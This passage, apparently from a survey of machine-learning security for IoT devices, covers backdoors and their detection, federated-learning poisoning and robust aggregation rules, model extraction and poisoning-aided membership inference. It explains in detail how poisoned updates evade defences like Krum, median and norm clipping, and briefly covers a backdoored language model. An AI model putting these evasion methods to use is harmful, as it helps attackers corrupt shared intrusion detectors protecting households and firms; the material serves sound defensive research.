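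Signatures don't help against the slow drift described above, because the compromised camera signs its own traffic and every record is accurate. The operator can limit how much of the training data comes from any one source. But even a limit of 1% would allow the umbrella backdoor, which needed about 0.9%.

### Searching for a trigger

Neural Cleanse, a well-known defence, searches, for each answer a model can give, for the smallest patch that makes the model give that answer for every image. If nine answers need patches of about 50 pixels and the tenth needs only 12, the tenth is probably the target of a backdoor.

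This search flagged seven of the nine models that Chen and colleagues had attacked. They then changed how their tool generates the trigger so that the target no longer stood out, and the search flagged none. Defences can also fail against physical triggers without such changes. Wenger and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse and three other defences did not work as expected when the triggers were worn objects, mainly because these defences assume that poisoned and clean images cause different behaviour inside a model.

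Compression makes detection even harder. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, tested five defences on a simple backdoor in two image datasets. The detection rate fell from 20% at full precision to 0% at 8 bits, while the backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time. One difficulty is that the search needs gradients, which current tools don't directly provide for quantized models, according to Chen and colleagues. A developer can get around this by simulating the rounding in ordinary arithmetic. When Pandey and Ye did this at 4 bits, Neural Cleanse found the backdoor in a traffic-sign model but not in a CIFAR-10 model.

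### Retraining

Retraining a suspect model on clean data may leave the backdoor untouched. In the small detector, the gradient for the trigger's weight is (p − y)x₄, and x₄ is 0 in every clean flow, so the weight stays at −5 however long the retraining lasts. Training on correctly labeled flows that contain the trigger would correct the weight, but the developer would have to know the trigger.

Many developers also shrink every weight slightly at each training step, which gradually weakens the backdoor. If each step removes 0.01% of a weight, the malicious flow triggers an alert again after about 8,700 steps. An attacker who expects this can plant a weight of −50, which takes almost 32,000 steps to shrink enough for the alert to return. A weight that large would be obvious in a four-feature detector, but the same effect would be harder to notice if it were spread over a large network.

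Wenger and colleagues mention backdoors that survive transfer learning, in which a developer adapts a borrowed model to a new task by retraining part of it. Removing small weights is also unreliable, since it left most of the attack intact in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*. Retraining from random parameters removes any backdoor in the old model, but the backdoor will return if the developer uses the same poisoned data.

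## Poisoning of federated learning by compromised devices

In federated learning, the server can't filter the training data. An attacker who controls a device can feed it false data and let it train as usual, which is called data poisoning. The attacker can also skip the training and send the server any numbers they choose, which is called model poisoning.

### How one device moves the average

The weighted average that the server usually computes, described earlier, can be written as

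G = (n₁W₁ + n₂W₂ + … + nₖWₖ) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ),

where Wᵢ is what device i sends and nᵢ is the number of examples it trained on.

Suppose ten devices with equal amounts of data each send a change to one weight. Nine honest devices send 0.1. The attacker controls the tenth and wants the average to be −0.5, so it sends −5.9:

(9 × 0.1 − 5.9) / 10 = −0.5.

The attacker usually can't see the other nine updates, but a rough guess of their sum is enough. If it guesses 0.8 when the sum is really 0.9, it sends −5.8, and the average is −0.49 instead of the intended −0.5. The median of the ten values stays at 0.1 however extreme the attacker's value is.

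A device can also lie about how much data it has. If nine honest devices each report 100 examples and the tenth claims 9,100, the tenth gets 91% of the weight and needs to send only −0.56. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) studied how a single malicious participant could make the shared model misclassify a few chosen inputs with high confidence.

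### Rules that resist extreme updates

A server can replace the average with a rule that limits the effect of outliers. Suppose four honest gateways send 0.08, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.14, and a compromised one sends −5.9. The plain average is −1.09.

The median rule sorts the values and takes the middle one, 0.10. The server repeats this for every parameter in an update, and a real update has thousands or more. Trimmed mean also sorts the values of each parameter, but it removes a fixed number of them from each end and averages the rest. Removing one from each end leaves 0.08, 0.10 and 0.11, which average 0.097.

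Krum compares whole updates. For each update gᵢ, the server computes

s(i) = the sum of ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 nearest other updates,

where n is the number of devices and f is the number the server assumes are compromised. It then keeps the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. With n = 5 and f = 1, each score covers the two nearest updates. The update of 0.10 has the lowest score, 0.01² + 0.02² = 0.0005, while the compromised gateway's score is about 72. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates.

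Norm clipping limits the length of each update to at most M, as DP-SGD does with gradients, then averages the updates. With M = 0.2, the compromised gateway's update of −5.9 becomes −0.2, and the average is 0.046. The compromised gateway still affects the average, but no more than an honest one could.

Similarity-based filters compare the directions of updates. In FLTrust, the server trains on its own small, clean dataset and computes the cosine of the angle between its update and each device's. It gives updates with a negative cosine no weight, rescales the others to the length of its own, and averages them, weighted by their cosines. FoolsGold compares devices with one another over many rounds and gives less weight to those whose updates are too alike, because fake devices run by one attacker tend to send similar updates. FLAME groups updates by direction, keeps the main group, clips the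 updates in it, and adds noise.

### Why honest devices can look like attackers

Now suppose all five gateways are honest, but the fifth is in a home with unusual traffic and sends −0.3.

| Rule | Compromised gateway sends −5.9 | Honest gateway sends −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −1.09 | 0.026 |
| Median | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.097 | 0.097 |
| Krum | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Norm clipping, M = 0.2 | 0.046 | 0.046 |

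Every rule except the average treats the unusual home like the attacker. FLTrust can make the same mistake. If the server's own update to two weights is (0.1, 0.1), the cosine similarity to that update is −0.70 for a compromised gateway that sends (−5.9, 0.1) and −0.20 for an honest gateway that sends (0.10, −0.15). FLTrust gives neither gateway any weight. FoolsGold could instead penalise thousands of identical thermostats that follow similar daily schedules.

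Aggregation rules designed to resist poisoning can greatly reduce accuracy even without an attacker. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared several such rules with plain averaging on CIFAR-10 photographs split unevenly among 1,000 devices. Plain averaging and trimmed mean reached 86.6% accuracy, Multi-Krum 86.2% and the median 84.2%, but Krum reached only 46.9% because it learns from one device per round.

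*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 attacks against 17 defences. The table shows average accuracy on CIFAR-10 under model poisoning. "Similar" means every device had the same mix of classes, and "different" means the mix varied between devices.

| Rule | One training step per round: similar / different | Several steps per round: similar / different |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 57.4% / 51.1% | 63.5% / 56.8% |
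| Krum | 65.8% / 43.9% | 73.7% / 57.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 67.1% / 46.0% | 73.6% / 71.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 62.6% / 56.1% | 64.1% / 64.3% |
| Median | 71.4% / 61.0% | 71.7% / 71.0% |
| Norm clipping | 65.8% / 63.5% | 64.9% / 67.6% |
| FLTrust | 75.4% / 69.3% | 72.7% / 70.8% |
| FLAME | 74.6% / 51.7% | 75.3% / 68.0% |

When devices held different data and took one training step per round, Krum and Multi-Krum did worse than no defence. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence exists for devices with different data. That seems too strong for these photographs, since the median's accuracy fell by less than a point when devices took several steps per round, as they usually do. The conclusion better fits their results on handwritten digits, where the median's accuracy fell from 86% to 60% even with several steps.

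FLTrust resisted poisoning best overall, but its server had clean data of the same kind as the devices' data. A manufacturer that could collect such a sample from its customers' homes would have less need for federated learning.

If an intrusion detector's training excludes a site with unusual traffic, that site could get more false alarms, or the shared model could fail to learn some attacks. *PVBRF-ID* (2026), which proposes a federated detector for oilfield networks, notes that neither of two comparable systems measured whether such sites were excluded. Secure aggregation makes these exclusions harder to check for.

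### Attacks that stay within the accepted range

An attacker who expects one of these rules can send less extreme updates. In the constrain-and-scale attack, the compromised device trains on a mixture of clean and backdoored data and minimises

αL_class + (1 − α)L_ano.

L_class is the error on that mixture, L_ano measures how unusual the update would look to the server, and α sets the balance between them. The device then multiplies its update by roughly the number of participants, so that averaging does not dilute the change. Norm clipping blocks most of this scaling, but the attacker can still send an update just under the limit in every round.

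Attackers with several devices can also split a backdoor's trigger among them. Each of four compromised cameras might train on a quarter of a printed pattern, so no single update contains the whole backdoor. The backdoor activates when someone later wears the complete pattern.

An attack called A Little Is Enough can defeat even the median with small changes. If ten of 50 devices are compromised and the honest values for some weight follow a bell curve, about 40% of the 40 honest values, or 16, are more than a quarter of a standard deviation below the mean. If the compromised devices all send the value at that point, 26 of the 50 values are at or below it, and the median becomes the attacker's value. The shift is small, but the attacker can repeat it for every weight in every round.

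Krum has a different weakness, which grows with the size of the model. If an update has 10,000 parameters and honest devices differ on each by a standard deviation of 0.05, two honest updates are typically about 7.1 apart, because many small differences add up. An attacker who sends the honest average with one parameter moved by 5, or 100 standard deviations, is also about 7.1 from each honest device, so the update's distance looks normal. The median or trimmed mean would easily remove this change because they treat each parameter separately. The MinMax attack exploits Krum's reliance on distance by searching for the largest change that keeps its update no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other.

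In the Fang attack, the attacker knows the server's aggregation rule and tailors the malicious updates to it. To attack Krum, the attacker moves the model by an amount λ in the direction opposite to honest training, simulates the server's choice, and adjusts λ until Krum selects the malicious update. If that fails, the attacker adds compromised devices that send nearly the same update, which lowers that update's Krum score.

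Careful attacks don't always do the most damage, because staying close to honest updates limits the harm an attacker can do. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, random noise cut CIFAR-10 accuracy from 71% to 50%, averaged over all the defences. This was about as much as the Fang attack, while MinMax cut accuracy only to 66%. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* that recent clipping and filtering defences also fail against attacks designed for them.

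### Poisoning a shared intrusion detector

Most of the attacks above require control of the machine that computes the model update. In a smart home, this is often the gateway, which tends to be better protected than the devices behind it. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System*, showed that an attacker can poison the model without compromising the gateways.

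"Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System" (Nguyen et al., 2020) describes an attack on DÏoT, a system in which each home's gateway learns the normal traffic of each type of device and sends the resulting model to a server, which combines the models from all homes. The attacker takes over a device and makes it send some attack traffic along with its normal traffic. The gateway trains on both, and the combined model gradually learns to accept the attack traffic as normal in every home. The experiments used recordings from 46 devices and attack traffic from the Mirai malware.

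If a compromised device sends too much attack traffic at once, the existing detector will flag the traffic and keep it out of the training data. In tests on five device types, this happened on average when attack traffic reached 36.7% of the amount of normal traffic. Nguyen and colleagues then simulated 100 gateways, each with about 3,000 packets of data from a weather station. When 20 of the gateways had a compromised device whose attack traffic equalled 35% of its normal traffic, the shared model accepted all the attack traffic. It also still accepted all the normal traffic, so its operator would have seen nothing wrong. The attack did not fully succeed only when 5% or fewer of the gateways were affected.

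The injected traffic equals 35% of normal traffic, or about a quarter of everything the device sends, although Nguyen and colleagues describe it as a small amount. It is also so close to the average detection limit that the detector would probably flag it on some types of device.

Lower amounts of attack traffic worked against two defences when 25 of the 100 gateways were affected. The first defence sorted the models into two groups and discarded the smaller one. It removed the poisoned models when attack traffic was 30% of normal traffic, but at 20% it missed them and the attack succeeded completely after three rounds. The second defence clipped the updates and added noise. It failed after four rounds when attack traffic was 20% or more of normal traffic, and at the highest noise level the detector also flagged 5.8% of normal traffic, which is far too much for a home.

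### Federated detectors in 2026

In *BRFID* (2026), one of three participants flipped the labels of its training data, but the shared model, a forest of decision trees, stayed close to its original accuracy of 99.96%. Only the attacker's own model got much worse. This doesn't contradict the DÏoT attack, because label flipping is crude and overall accuracy would barely change if a detector missed just one kind of attack. The traffic also came from CICIDS2017, a dataset recorded mainly on ordinary computers. *SecureDyn-FL* (2026) uses a better measure, reporting accuracy on the targeted classes separately from the others.

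*FedTether* (Al-Masri, 2026) proposes a rule for IoT networks that gives an update less weight the further it is from the median, but ignores small deviations to avoid penalising honest devices with different data. With up to 40% of devices compromised, the rule beat other robust rules by as much as 42 percentage points, and it stayed accurate under large malicious updates that reduced plain averaging to near-random guessing. It matched plain averaging under stealthy attacks, which is good for accuracy but suggests that the rule does little to remove malicious updates that resemble honest ones.

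### How many devices can an attacker control?

Shejwalkar and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google, argue that such compromise rates are unrealistic. For a phone keyboard with a billion installations, 25% would mean 250 million compromised phones. They estimate that attackers could poison the data on at most 0.1% of devices in a large federation, and control the updates of at most 0.01%.

The argument that large-scale poisoning is unlikely rests mainly on cost. An attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each and bypass their protections, rent a botnet, or build one by compromising a popular app. The attacker would then have to avoid detection and keep up with changes to the training software. Anyone able to do all this could make more money from bank fraud or ransomware. An insider who could reach 10% or more of the devices could probably control the server too.

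Random selection of devices also protects a large federation. If the server picks 50 devices per round and 0.01% of all devices in the federation are compromised, only about one round in 200 includes a compromised device, but if 20% are compromised, almost every round does.

In their simulations, robust rules kept accuracy losses to at most 1 percentage point at these rates. Norm clipping did about as well as rules that need more computation, and limiting how much data each device could contribute stopped most data poisoning. Their evidence for plain averaging is less clear. In one part of the paper, they report that model poisoning at a rate of 0.01% lowered accuracy by 10 points on a dataset of handwritten characters, but in another part they give the loss as about 2 points. A 10-point loss would hardly support their description of plain averaging as highly robust.

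They also studied only attacks that reduce accuracy in general, whereas an intruder would prefer a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues tested backdoors and other targeted attacks on handwritten-digit recognition, using similar data across devices and several steps per round. The attacks succeeded 90.9% of the time on average against plain averaging and 91.0% against norm clipping. Against FLAME, they succeeded 6.3% of the time, or 40.3% when the devices' data differed. The benchmark simulated too few devices to test a compromise rate of 0.1%, so norm clipping might do better in a large federation.

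### Cameras and botnets

The cost estimates assume reasonably secure phones. IoT devices can be much cheaper to take over because units of one product share weaknesses. *Operation CameraSwarm* (2026), a report published in August by the security company Hunt.io, describes how a single operator compromised more than 14,530 Dahua cameras in 35 days. The operator relied on weak passwords, known software flaws and the manufacturer's cloud service, using tools written largely by other people. On 1,923 of the cameras, the operator left a hidden account that survives a password change and, in most versions of the software, a factory reset. Lasting access of this kind would help an attacker who has to send updates over many rounds.

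In October, Ukraine's computer emergency team warned that attackers can identify Chinese-made Dahua surveillance cameras in large numbers because their serial numbers are predictable (Antoniuk, 2026).

If these 14,530 cameras were among a million training a model together, 1.45% of the cameras would be compromised. That is 145 times the 0.01% limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for model poisoning. With 50 cameras per round, about half of all rounds would include at least one compromised camera. The federation would need more than 145 million cameras for the compromised share to fall below that limit.

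This comparison is limited because none of the reports says that the cameras train models, and an administrator's account on a camera doesn't necessarily let an attacker change its training software. Poisoning a camera's data would be easier. The limit for data poisoning is 0.1% of the devices in a federation, which the compromised cameras would exceed in any federation of fewer than 14.5 million. SecurityWeek's *Threat Actor Hacks 14,000 IP Cameras in Ukraine and Russia* notes that the operator's intended use of the cameras is unknown.

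The Mirai botnet infected more than 145,000 devices, according to slides by Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues for their talk *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based Intrusion Detection System*. Its code is still in use, as Poireault (2026) reports in *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies*. In *Уязвимости с 2013 года и алгоритм RC4*, Antipov (2026) describes a botnet called Dysphoria with 200,000 devices, some of which have flaws known since 2013.

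These botnets flood websites or relay other people's traffic, which supports the argument that criminals have more profitable uses for infected devices than poisoning a keyboard model. But an intrusion detector is a more attractive target, because a botnet's operator benefits directly if detectors learn to accept the botnet's traffic. The infected devices already produce that traffic, so poisoning would take little extra work.

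The relevant share may also be much higher than a botnet's share of all IoT devices. DÏoT trains a separate model for each type of device, so for a particular type of camera, the relevant share is the percentage of gateways monitoring such cameras that have a compromised one on their network. A flaw in that type of camera could plausibly affect more than 5% of those gateways, even if hardly any other devices are infected.

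### Small federations

One compromised participant is 1% of a federation of 100 gateways, but a third of a federation of three factories. Krum requires n > 2f + 2, where n is the number of participants and f is the number that may be compromised, so it can't be used with fewer than five participants if one of them may be compromised.

Shejwalkar and colleagues reply that small federations usually consist of organisations such as banks and hospitals, which are bound by contracts and maintain their systems professionally. They consider model poisoning unlikely there, and found data poisoning completely ineffective even against plain averaging. This is a good argument for banks but a weaker one for a factory with old sensors, where a compromised sensor can feed the site's detector false data without anyone breaking a contract or hacking the training computer. Each organisation's data in their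 tests also came from many users, whereas one busy camera might produce much of the traffic at a small site.

Some precautions are easy to apply with any number of devices. In the example with ten devices, capping each device at 100 examples would cut the weight of the one that claimed 9,100 from 91% to 10%, and clipping updates at 0.2 would change its update from −5.9 to −0.2. With both precautions, the average update would be 0.07. A server can also limit how many devices of one product it selects per round, so that a flaw in one camera product doesn't give an attacker control of most of the selected devices. This limit doesn't help when the server trains a separate model for each product, as DÏoT does.

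## How one attack helps another, and how defences conflict

Attackers can use one attack to get the access or knowledge they need for the next. Some defences that block one attack make another easier.

### From a copied model to evasion

An attacker who has a copy of a model can compute its gradients. About 30 queries are enough to copy the example intrusion detector, even if the attacker learns only whether each flow passes. The attacker can then use the copy to find, without triggering any more alerts, that changing each feature by just over 0.23 hides the malicious flow. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) credits Papernot and colleagues with the first use of a stolen model to craft adversarial examples.

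*Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026) measured how much copying a model helps an attacker fool it, using an 8-bit image classifier of the kind that runs on microcontrollers. The attacker submitted 50,000 images, saw only the predicted labels, and used them to train a copy. Such copies agreed with their targets on 82% to 84% of predictions. Adversarial examples made on the copy cut the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs by 47.3 points, from 85.3% to 38.0%. The best attack without a copy cut it by only 19.7 points, although that attacker also saw confidence scores.

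Much of this gain comes from quantization. Without a copy, an attacker has to estimate gradients by making tiny changes to an input and watching the score. If the example detector rounded packet count to the nearest 0.1, raising it from 0.80 to 0.81 would leave the score unchanged, and the attacker would estimate a weight of 0 instead of 4. The copy uses full-precision numbers, so a tiny change can alter its score. Against full-precision models, the copy-based attack did worse than existing ones. Earlier findings that quantized models resist evasion may therefore partly reflect the use of attacks that don't suit them.

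The attacker in these tests had strong advantages, including images from the target's own training set and a way to feed images directly into the device instead of through its camera. At the camera's maximum of 30 images per second, 50,000 queries take at least 28 minutes. Huckelberry and colleagues argue that an attacker could then print one reusable sticker or clothing pattern, but they tested only digital changes, made separately for each image.

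An attacker who has no copy of the target model can design altered inputs using a model trained on similar data, but these may not fool the target. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) tested models that recognise people's activities from disturbances in Wi-Fi signals. When the signal was 10,000 times as powerful as the attacker's change, inputs designed to fool one model almost never fooled another trained on the same data. When the signal was only about three times as powerful, they succeeded 14.5% of the time on one dataset and 22.1% on another. Attacks that used full knowledge of the target were much more effective.

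Partial knowledge from a side channel may be enough to help an attacker evade a model. In *Energon* (2025), attackers used a graphics processor's power and temperature to infer the architectures of two vision transformers, then built substitutes. Adversarial examples made using the substitutes fooled the original models about 93% of the time, though a good guess at the architecture might have worked nearly as well. Qaiss and colleagues point out that a copy recovered from power measurements doesn't need exact weights to be useful for evasion.

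### Poisoning that exposes training records

Membership inference works poorly on typical records. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker can make it work better by adding mislabelled copies of a record to the training data. If the genuine record is also there, its label conflicts with the copies' labels, so it has an unusually large effect on the model and is easier to detect.

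The effect is easiest to see in a classifier that takes a vote among the three most similar training examples. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether the classifier was trained on a certain recording of someone walking. The attacker adds three recordings to the training data: two exact copies, one labelled "walking" and one "running", and a slightly altered copy labelled "running". A single query with the original recording then reveals with certainty whether it was in the training data. If it was, it and the two exact copies vote 2–1 for "walking". If it wasn't, the altered copy gets the third vote, and the result is 2–1 for "running".

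The results are less clear-cut for neural networks, but poisoning still helps membership inference a great deal. The table shows the share of training-set members that a LiRA-based attack identified at a 0.1% false positive rate.

| Target | Without poisoning | With poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 8 mislabelled copies of each | 7% | 59% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs, mislabelled copies of each | 22% | 69% |
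| The 5% of CIFAR-10 photographs hardest to identify, 4 copies of each | 0.1% | 43% |
| All of another party's CIFAR-10 photographs, with half the training data poisoned | 9% | 16% |

Eight copies made up only 0.03% of the training data. Records that were already easy to identify gained little, so the attack mostly removes the protection that typical records have. It also reduces the need for shadow models. With 16 copies, a simple confidence threshold found 43% of members, up from 0.1%.

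The attacker must know the record, or one much like it, before training starts. When the attacker used a similar image instead of the exact one, the share of members found fell by a factor of less than 1.6. This could matter for sensor data, where a neighbour might know a household's routine but not its exact meter readings. However, the experiments used images, census records and text.

Limiting how much any one example can add to the training loss removed most of the advantage gained by poisoning, though ordinary membership inference still worked. A much stricter limit made ordinary inference almost no better than guessing, but it lowered the model's accuracy from 91% to 87%, and poisoning again raised the attack's success by up to three times.

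### One dismantled device and the rest of the fleet

An attacker can buy one device, develop an attack on it, and reuse that attack against every unit with the same model. The attack in *Breaking TinyML* takes 50,000 queries to copy a model. If 100,000 cameras share one set of parameters, the attacker needs those queries only once, whereas copying 100,000 separately trained models would take 5 billion. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026) adds that firmware and communication protocols taken from one device help with attacks on the others.

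An adversarial example that works on the unit the attacker bought should work equally well on identical units, except where lighting, position or network traffic differs. This is inferred from the units' shared parameters and does not rest on a measured comparison of uniform and varied fleets.

Adversarial patches may still work after a software update. *Beyond Crash* (2026) made patches for one driving model and tested them on a related model with a partly different architecture, both as released and after further training. The patches worked every time on one of the paper's two measures of success, and on the other they did about as well as when the attacker knew the target's weights. Both models used the same type of image-processing network, which probably helped. Even so, a manufacturer should test known patches against an updated model before assuming the update has stopped them.

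### Adversarial training and leaks of training data

Defences can have side effects because they change what a model learns. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, propose that overfitting and memorisation explain many of these effects.

Adversarial training is the best-documented case of a defence against one attack making another easier. It teaches a model to give the same answer everywhere in a small region around each training record, which can make those records easier to identify as training data. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10. Membership inference was right 57.4% of the time on the ordinary network and 75.7% on the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained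 network withstood attacks on 96% of its training photographs but only 47% of new ones, and the attacker exploited this gap.

The leak grew with the size of the changes that the network learned to resist. Membership-inference accuracy was 66.5% for changes of up to 2 steps out of 255 in each colour value, 72.4% for 4 steps and 75.7% for 8. The leak also grew with the size of the network, so a microcontroller model may leak less, but small networks also gain less robustness from this training. Song and colleagues measured only average accuracy, so their results don't show how many members an attacker could identify with few false positives.

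Defences against model inversion, which reconstructs training data, can also make a model less robust. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) found that several of these defences work by making the model rely on features that small changes to an input can easily disrupt.

Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, tested 13 kinds of training on face recognisers. The usual attack suited some defences badly, which is the only reason they had seemed to escape the trade-off between privacy and robustness. For a defence called NegLS, giving the attack a different loss and larger steps raised the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier matched to the right person from 10.5% to 69.2%. The result also depended on the classifier. For one adversarially trained model, the first classifier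 matched 43.0% of the reconstructions, while an adversarially trained classifier matched 90.1% of the same images.

After both corrections, robustness predicted leakage much better, although not perfectly. The attacker needed the model's parameters and a generator of realistic faces. Someone who has copied the model from a door camera could meet both conditions, but the result provides little evidence about vibration or traffic data.

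### Adversarial training and extraction

Evidence that adversarial training makes models easier to copy is weaker. Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022), in *Careful What You Wish For*, copied classifiers of house numbers by querying them with unrelated photographs. After 15,000 queries, a copy of the ordinary model was 57.2% accurate, while copies of adversarially trained models were 59.4% to 65.4% accurate. After 50,000 queries, the advantage had almost disappeared, with the copy of the ordinary model at 84.3% and the others at 84.1% to 86.8%. The attacker also received the full list of class probabilities, which many small devices don't return.

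*AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) retested the effect on four datasets. The table shows how often the copy agreed with the original. The figures for ordinary models come from a separate experiment in the same paper, so small differences mean little.

| Dataset | Ordinary model | Weakest adversarial training | Strongest adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | 99.1% | 95.3% | 98.3% |
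| Clothing images | 92.9% | 92.4% | 96.2% |
| Faces | 94.6% | 87.9% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.5% | 83.9% | 86.8% |

Waheed and colleagues conclude that adversarial training may make a model easier to copy. But copies agreed with their originals clearly more often than copies of ordinary models did only for the strongly trained clothing and face models. The strongly trained face model was only 66% accurate and may have given nearly the same answer for every image, which would make it very easy to copy.

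In another test, an outlier filter removed up to 40% of the training records. The models became less accurate, but the filter had no clear effect on how faithfully an attacker could copy them.

### Secure aggregation and poisoning filters

Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, but the median, Krum and similar filters need to compare them. In the earlier example, four gateways are honest and a compromised one sends −5.9. With secure aggregation, the server receives only the sum, −5.47, which shows that something is wrong but not which gateway is responsible. If the attacker sends −0.3 instead, the sum is 0.13 and may look normal.

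One compromise is to divide the devices into groups, use secure aggregation within each group, and take the median of the group averages. Larger groups hide individual devices better but are more likely to include one that an attacker controls. If attackers control 1% of devices, about 90% of groups of ten contain none of them, so the median should remain reliable. With groups of 100, only about 37% contain none, and attackers could control the median.

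Each device can also attach a cryptographic proof that its update is within a size limit, without revealing the update. With a limit of 0.2, this would block an update of −5.9 but not one of −0.2. The proof requires extra computation and radio traffic. Neither method prevents the *Truth Serum* attack, in which a participant follows the protocol but trains on mislabelled records.

### Differential privacy, rare classes and backdoors

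Differential privacy limits each record's influence, which makes rare classes harder to learn. In the earlier example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 hardly changed the summed gradient of 1,000 flows. If a rare attack has only five flows in the batch, each contributing 0.05, the noise's standard deviation is 40% of their total.

Overall accuracy can hide this loss. In the earlier gateway example, where 100 of 100,000 flows are malicious, a detector that caught 50 of them instead of 95 would lose only 0.045 percentage points of accuracy. Operators should therefore compare detection rates for each type of attack before and after adding differential privacy.

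The same limit on influence can weaken a backdoor if the attacker has few poisoned records. Waheed and colleagues tested this on a language model with three billion parameters and 67,349 training records. With 67 poisoned records, the backdoor worked 98.9% of the time after ordinary training and 2.0% after private training with an ε of 1. With 3,367 poisoned records, it still worked 98.6% of the time. Private training lowered accuracy by up to 7.6 points at an ε of 1 and by up to 2.0 points at the weaker setting of 8.

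Results on smaller models are less encouraging. Waheed and colleagues cite earlier work in which private models were sometimes more vulnerable to poisoning, because private training and poisoning both reduced accuracy on the same records. Studies also disagree about whether private training makes evasion easier.

### Predicting which defences conflict

Two defences tend to conflict when one removes something the other relies on. Many watermarks are backdoors planted by the model's owner, so adversarial training and differential privacy can erase them along with an attacker's backdoor. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) describes one way to protect a watermark from adversarial training, by building it from larger input changes than the training teaches the model to resist.

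They also turned this principle into a quick check of whether two defences are compatible. On 30 untried combinations, its balanced accuracy was 86%, compared with 36% for the simpler rule that defences are compatible if they act at different stages. A manufacturer could use the check to choose which combinations to test, but would still have to measure energy use and delay on the device.

The table covers defences from this and earlier sections. Some entries follow from how a defence works, and "untested" means none of the studies described so far measured the effect.

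| Defence | Evasion | Extraction | Membership inference and reconstruction | Poisoning and backdoors | Energy and delay attacks | Cost on a small device |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Helps | No clear effect | Harms | No clear effect | Helps against phantom objects | None at inference; much more computation if the device trains |
| Filter for altered traffic | Helps | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Decisions take about 2.3 times as long |
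| PatchCleanser | Helps against small patches | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | At least 36 inferences per image |
| Labels without scores | No clear effect | Helps | Untested | Untested | Untested | None |
| Encrypted model storage | Untested | Helps against file copying | Untested | Untested | Untested | Time and energy for decryption, or special hardware |
| Masking | Untested | Helps against side channels | Untested | Untested | Untested | 2.8 times the running time in one design; a circuit 5.9 times larger in another |
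| Differential privacy | No clear effect | Untested | Helps | Helps against few poisoned records | Untested | None at inference; more memory and computation if the device trains |
| Secure aggregation | Untested | Untested | Helps against an honest server | Harms, by blocking filters | Untested | Extra computation and radio traffic in each round |
| Median and similar filters | Untested | Untested | Harms, if the server gives up secure aggregation | Helps against many attacks | Untested | None; the server does the work |
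| Removal of suspect training data | Untested | No clear effect | Untested | Helps against wrong labels | Untested | None at inference |
| Limits on time or detections | Harms, by discarding real objects | Untested | Untested | Untested | Helps | Very little |

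## How far laboratory results apply to deployed systems

Most detection rates and attack success rates for IoT models come from tests on laboratory recordings or standard photo datasets. A detector that performs well on this data may fail on a customer's network, and an attack that defeats it may take more work than a criminal needs to do.

### How IoT traffic datasets are made

Researchers rarely have labelled recordings of real intrusions. Privacy rules prevent them from using most company traffic, and nobody knows for certain which flows in the available recordings were malicious. Researchers therefore build a small network, record its traffic during normal use and during their own attacks, and label the recordings.

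ToN-IoT and BoT-IoT come from a cyber range, a network built for practising attacks, at UNSW Canberra in Australia. Debicha and colleagues describe the ToN-IoT network as a testbed of virtual machines and hosts running Windows, Linux and Kali, a version of Linux for security testing. *Exploring Robust Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes three more datasets. CICIoT2023 used 105 real devices arranged like a smart home and 33 kinds of attack, and Edge-IIoTset used 13 real sensors and 14 kinds. The MedBIoT data came from a network of 83 physical and emulated devices infected with real malware, including Mirai. It covers how the malware spread but not the attacks it can launch afterwards.

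Researchers can also introduce errors when they convert recordings into tables of flows. *IoTGeM* (2024) compared the IoTID20 dataset with the recordings it was made from and found that, for many attacks, the dataset has far more samples than the recordings have packets. This should be impossible, because every flow contains at least one packet. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) cites an analysis of seven popular datasets that found six recurring design flaws, including wrong labels and too little variety, and linked them to poor results in real use.

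### Timestamps, addresses and repeated flows

Laboratory attacks usually run on a schedule and come from a few machines, so a detector can score well by learning the schedule or the machines. Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, looked for such shortcuts in CyberFlowIoT-GICAP, a dataset of 3.6 million flows. A single computer sent 99.5% of the attack flows, excluding one category in which the attacker relays other devices' traffic. Each type of attack also had its own recording period.

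The table shows macro-F1 scores for several detectors trained on different sets of features and tested on recording sessions they had not seen. Macro-F1 is a score out of 100 that counts both missed attacks and false alarms and gives benign and malicious traffic equal weight. LightGBM is a close relative of XGBoost.

| Features | LightGBM | Random forest | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, ports, protocol details and addresses | 88.4 | 89.1 | 89.9 |
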